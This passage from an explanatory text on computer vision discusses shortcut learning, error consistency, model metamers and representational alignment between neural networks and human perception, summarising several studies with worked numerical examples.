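A high score on an out-of-distribution test is stronger evidence that a model isn't relying on a shortcut when the shortcut would often give the wrong answer. If the background suggests the wrong animal in every test picture, a model with 90% accuracy can have followed the background in at most 10% of them. But a model could get the same score by following the background every time if it still suggests the right animal in 90% of the pictures. Two models with equal scores may therefore use different features, so underspecification is a problem for out-of-distribution tests as well as ordinary ones.

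When the shortcut does fail on a test, a high score is good evidence that the model's features are right for generalising across that change. It is much weaker evidence that they are the features people use, since models and people make different mistakes on LAION-C. It also cannot show that the features are right by definition. A model asked how many legs a dog has could answer "four" whenever it sees a dog, without counting, and do well on new photographs from almost any country, camera or season.

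## Do networks learn the features people use, and does that help them generalise?

A network can recognise sketches, mosaics and half-hidden objects without using the features people use. To test whether it uses them, researchers measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a network and a person, treat the same things as similar. Nobody can read a person's features directly, so researchers mostly compare how people and networks respond to the same pictures.

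### Which picture is the odd one out?

Suppose we show someone a lizard, a fern and a dog and ask which is the odd one out. Most people would probably pick the fern, because the other two are animals. Someone thinking about colour would pick the dog.

Researchers can get an answer to the same question from a network. They take the network's activity for each picture, which is a list of numbers, and measure the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. Suppose a network has one unit for greenness and one for animals, and the lizard scores 3 and 1, the fern 3 and 0, and the dog 0 and 2. The lizard's similarity is 9 with the fern and 2 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the same two features were weighted differently, so that the animal scores were four times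 as large, the lizard's similarity with the dog would be 32, and the fern would be the odd one out.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human choices among pictures of 1,854 objects with 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet. It used each set of choices to estimate how similar every pair of objects was, and the human and network estimates had a correlation of 0.55.

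The researchers fitted a set of dimensions to each set of choices to find out where people and the network differed. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, usually close to zero, and objects are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions. The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70. Two raters looked at each dimension's highest-scoring pictures and classified the dimension as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated the human choices, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated the network's. Other networks also had this visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

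Even dimensions that seemed to match turned out to differ. On one that seemed to represent animals, people's scores were high for animals generally, but the network's were very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Two standard ways of interpreting networks, heat maps of the important parts of a picture and artificial pictures designed to score highly on a dimension, had missed this and suggested that the network's dimensions fit their labels.

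Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. They found that people and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. For instance, given two green frogs and a red ball, both might reject the ball, but people would do so because the frogs are animals and the network because they are green.

This is good evidence that people and VGG-16 judge similarity differently, but weaker evidence about how they recognise objects. Someone comparing a lizard with a dog can use everything she knows about animals, but may need much less of that knowledge to recognise a lizard. Mahner and colleagues accept that people, like VGG-16, may recognise objects by a mainly visual strategy.

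The network may also contain a human feature but give it little weight, as in the example with the lizard. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) therefore measures agreement with people twice, first using the network's own similarities and then after fitting a linear transformation of its representation to human answers. If agreement on new pictures rises after the transformation, the network already had information that its own similarities didn't reflect.

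### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Another approach is to look at which pictures people and networks get wrong. Raw agreement is misleading, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect them to be both right or both wrong on a share

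c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the pictures. If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For LAION-C, Li and colleagues measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. For example, two observers who are each 80% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually do so on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

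A high κ doesn't prove that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two programs that sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result. A low κ is more informative. It suggests that the strategies differ, because observers with the same strategy should find the same pictures difficult.

In the 2020 experiments, sixteen CNNs agreed closely with one another, but their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy or rotated photographs. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second before choosing one of 16 categories.

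| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | about 1 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Noisy Student, a CNN that learned partly from labels produced by other networks, was the most accurate model and beat people by a large margin, but its mistakes were among the least like people's. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate than the standard one, but its mistakes were slightly more like people's. So models that are more accurate on unfamiliar pictures do not always make more human-like mistakes. These models are old, but the later results on LAION-C suggest that this is still true.

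On five of the seventeen datasets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks made mistakes that were more like people's. On the other twelve, where the best models matched or beat people, the more accurate networks' mistakes were no more like people's.

Part of this pattern may come from the formula for κ. Suppose people are right on 80% of the pictures. A network that is right on 50% must disagree with them on at least 30%, so its κ can't exceed 0.4. The limit is 0.86 for a network with 75% accuracy and 0.35 for one with 95%. The highest possible κ therefore rises until the network's accuracy matches people's, then falls.

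The networks seem to agree with each other largely because of their training data. On sketches, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, was 0.74. Between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other on repainted ones, it was 0.44. On stylised pictures, the figures were 0.56 and 0.09, though on silhouettes they were almost equal. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data may make the same mistakes because they have learned the same shortcuts.

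### Pictures that look the same only to a network

Researchers can't tell from a network's errors what it ignores when it is right, but they can investigate this with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. To people, for example, a suitable mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. The earlier network that sorted stars and moons by the number of white pixels would have stranger metamers, such as a star and a random scatter of white dots with the same number of white pixels.

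Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for real networks as follows:

1. Choose a photograph and record the network's activity at one of its layers.
2. Start with a picture of random noise and measure how far its activity at that layer is from the photograph's.
3. Keep the network fixed and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce the difference.
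4. Accept the result only if the two activities match far better than those of unrelated pictures and the network puts both pictures in the same category.

The later layers receive only what the chosen layer passes on, so they also respond the same way to both pictures. If the network discards only information that people don't use to recognise objects, people should recognise the same kind of object in the metamer as in the photograph, even if the two don't look identical.

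Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from ten standard vision networks and asked them to choose one of 16 categories for each. People recognised most metamers from early layers, but did little better than chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, as did speech recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers often sounded like noise. Four of the first five vision networks had been among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a network can do well on that benchmark without ignoring the same things as people.

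Training on repainted pictures, which increases shape bias, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did, although metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. An adversarial example is the reverse of a metamer, since it looks unchanged to people but changes the network's answer. Making a network resist adversarial examples therefore doesn't automatically make its metamers recognisable. Feather and colleagues found that, of two modified CNNs that resisted adversarial changes equally well, one had much more recognisable metamers.

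Networks generally couldn't recognise the late metamers of other standard networks either. Networks whose metamers were more recognisable to people also had metamers that other networks recognised more often. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

Individual people might have their own metamers too, in which case these results would not show a defect specific to networks. Nobody can check this, because making metamers requires access to all the activity in a system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the effect, so recognition must be possible without it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in people.

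Passing or failing the test also doesn't settle whether a network uses human features. A network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a picture of a cow would be the picture itself. A network that fails may still use human features on real photographs, because it never encounters anything like a metamer in ordinary use.

### Why the methods can disagree

A hypothetical network might recognise animals by patches of fur. In ordinary photographs, most things with fur are animals, so the network might group pictures much as people do. Blurring the photographs removes the fur, so the network fails on pictures that people still recognise, which lowers its error consistency with them. For this network, a scatter of furry patches could be a metamer for a dog, although people would see no dog in it.

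Two observers could also fail on the same pictures while using different features. For example, heavy blur makes small objects hard to recognise by almost any method.

Training on the same photographs pushes networks towards similar answers on pictures like those, but does little to determine how they respond to patterns that no photograph contains. This explains how ResNet-50 and VGG-16 can make similar mistakes even though standard networks rarely recognise each other's metamers. A single alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pictures it came from.

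### Do networks converge as they improve?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input. It suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a related prediction about concepts.

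The main evidence compares image models with language models. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examines the experiments, the measure works like this:

1. Take 1,024 pictures with captions. The image model turns each picture into a vector, and the language model does the same with each caption.
2. For each item, find the ten nearest other items in each model's space.
3. Calculate the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common, and average it over all the items.

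If three of a cow's ten neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 0.3. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had higher scores.

*Back into Plato's Cave* reports that this trend weakens as the collection grows, in tests with up to about a million items. A small collection can make agreement too easy. If only eleven of the items are animals, two models that can only distinguish animals from other things will agree on all ten neighbours of the cow. With thousands of cows in the collection, the models also have to agree on which cows are most alike.

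In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) correct for a statistical problem in how models are compared. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 24 layers give 576, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by accident. To measure this effect, they shuffled the items so that one model's representation of a cow might be matched with the other's representation of a teapot. They then corrected the real scores for the agreement that remained after shuffling.

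According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the upward trends in measures that compare whole representations, while the trends in shared neighbours remained. Larger models increasingly agreed on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this more limited convergence Aristotelian.

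Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself could have removed the trend in whole representations, because of how it treats the highest score over many layers. They conclude that whether global convergence exists is still an open question.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify this. It can be too weak a standard to count two representations as the same whenever some linear transformation turns one into the other. With 1,000 pictures and 4,000 units, for example, such a transformation usually exists even if the representations are unrelated. If we instead require the distances between pictures to be equal in both representations, models with different designs and training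 objectives will generally not match.

Agreement between networks may also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a measure of whole representations called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The average similarity was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score doesn't require learning. The similarity of trained models isn't necessarily left over from their untrained state, though, since training may have replaced one kind of similarity with another. The result also doesn't directly contradict Huh and colleagues, who claim that among trained models, better ones are more alike than worse ones.

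*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis and calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may be accidental correlation. It recommends studying how a model uses its representations in particular tasks, which Freiesleben's test for concepts also requires.

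The surviving evidence best supports the modest claim that more capable models agree more about which things are close neighbours. Such agreement wouldn't show that the models use the features people use, or reliable ones, because networks trained on the same photographs of cows in pastures could all group cows with grass.

### The same picture from different insides

Even when two systems behave identically, their representations can differ. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) argues this using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour.

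Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the variations they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by the usual method to reproduce the same pictures. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up that also uses Picbreeder networks, the trained networks gave the right picture but tended to have disorganised internal patterns. Small changes to their weights altered the picture incoherently, whereas changes to the Picbreeder networks' weights produced meaningful variations.

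Suppose both networks draw a face. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might widen the mouth while keeping the face symmetrical. A similar change in the trained network might distort the left cheek and part of the background. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's disorganised structure a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits what should be one feature into pieces and mixes unrelated features together.

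When models are underspecified, researchers can usually find a difference between them by testing them on new inputs. Here the two networks agree on every pixel of the picture, so no test of the picture can distinguish them. The difference appears only when the weights change, as they do in further training. A network with one feature for the whole mouth should find it easier to learn a new expression than one that has to change many unrelated pieces.

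It is unclear how far this applies to image classifiers. A network that draws one picture has little need for features that work elsewhere, while a classifier has to handle many pictures of many objects. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the Picbreeder process produced the tidier representations, because people selected the pictures over many generations and probably favoured networks whose variations were interesting.

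### Training a network to see similarity as people do

If the features people use are good, making a network's representations more like people's should help it generalise. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested this by changing networks instead of only comparing them. They argue that networks capture fine similarities, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. For example, one vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

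Changing this directly would require far more human judgements than anyone has collected, so the researchers used a "teacher" network to produce artificial ones:

1. They took an existing model trained on images and text, and fitted a linear transformation of its representation to human odd-one-out choices. This teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time on test data. The best possible score was about 67%, because people don't always agree with each other.
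2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into broad groups. They then made sets of three pictures, with two from one group and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pair each two of the three.
3. They trained several other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the loss for each set of three is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the pairs probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is then 0.18, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student therefore learns how uncertain the judgement is as well as which answer is most likely.

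To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the networks matched the most common human answer 36% to 57% of the time before the new training and 66% to 69% afterward. Guessing would match it 33% of the time, and a typical person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The students were also more uncertain about the sets that took people longer to judge.

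They then generalised better in three kinds of test:

- With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset.
- On BREEDS, where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of the same category, accuracy improved for every network on every dataset. In a test like this, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others.
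- On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy improved for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the representation and then measured the effect. But the teacher was a strong model, and some of the improvement may have come from what it had learned before it was aligned with human judgements. To attribute the improvement to those judgements, we would need to compare these students with others trained by the same teacher before alignment.

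The tests also favour networks that group things as people do. People chose the categories in these datasets, and BREEDS tests the kind of broad categories that the new training emphasised. A network that groups lizards with dogs will learn "animal" from one example more easily, because "animal" is a human grouping. We have less reason to expect a benefit in tasks whose answers don't depend on human categories, such as predicting sex from a photograph of the retina, or choosing chess moves as AlphaZero does. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement has flaws and may vary between cultures, so perfect alignment may not always be desirable.

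### Is alignment necessary?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used information theory to predict that networks with high or low alignment with human representations would learn better from a few examples than those in between. They found the same U-shaped pattern among 491 vision models.

A simple case shows how low alignment could help and how such a curve can arise. Suppose you want to know whether a friend thinks a lizard is more like a fern or a dog, and you can only ask someone else. If that person always agrees with your friend, you can rely on her answer. If she always disagrees, you can reverse her answer and learn just as much. If she agrees half the time, her answer is useless.

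Real networks are unlikely to reverse human judgements so neatly. Some poorly aligned networks may instead have good features that people don't use. The 491 models presumably also differ in many other ways, such as size and training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether alignment caused their success.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that highly aligned models performed better under changed conditions and on natural pictures that networks tend to misclassify. They conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. Noisy Student supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since it had the highest accuracy on altered pictures even though its mistakes were among the least like those people make.

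The metamer results fit less well with the first half. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model's metamers were and how well it performed on altered pictures (−0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another). Muttenthaler and colleagues aligned networks differently, by changing which ordinary photographs the networks represented as similar. This could easily help with new photographs even if the networks' metamers still looked like noise.

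### Features that people overlook

The features people use can also be the wrong ones for a task. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) studied how people learn to classify objects in a new, artificial environment without familiar categories to rely on. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the category better. When several features predicted the category, people learned only one of them.

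This resembles the behaviour of Shah and colleagues' networks, which used one simple feature and ignored others that were more accurate, but the causes may differ. Malhotra and colleagues raise the possibility that people prefer shape because of how their visual system and mind work, while CNNs acquire the preference only if it helps them on their training data. If so, a person and a CNN with the same shape bias could behave very differently in a new environment where colour is the better guide, because the CNN might learn to use colour while the person continued to rely on shape.

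A preference for shape isn't necessarily a mistake. Outside the laboratory, an object usually keeps its shape when the light changes or somebody paints it, so someone who ignores a colour that has predicted well in a few dozen examples may be avoiding a shortcut. She is less accurate in the experiment, but she might do better if the colours later changed.

A preference for shape is a handicap where shape is a poor guide to what something is, as with the fields in Burgert and colleagues' satellite pictures. Making a network rely on shape as people do would probably make it worse at recognising those fields.
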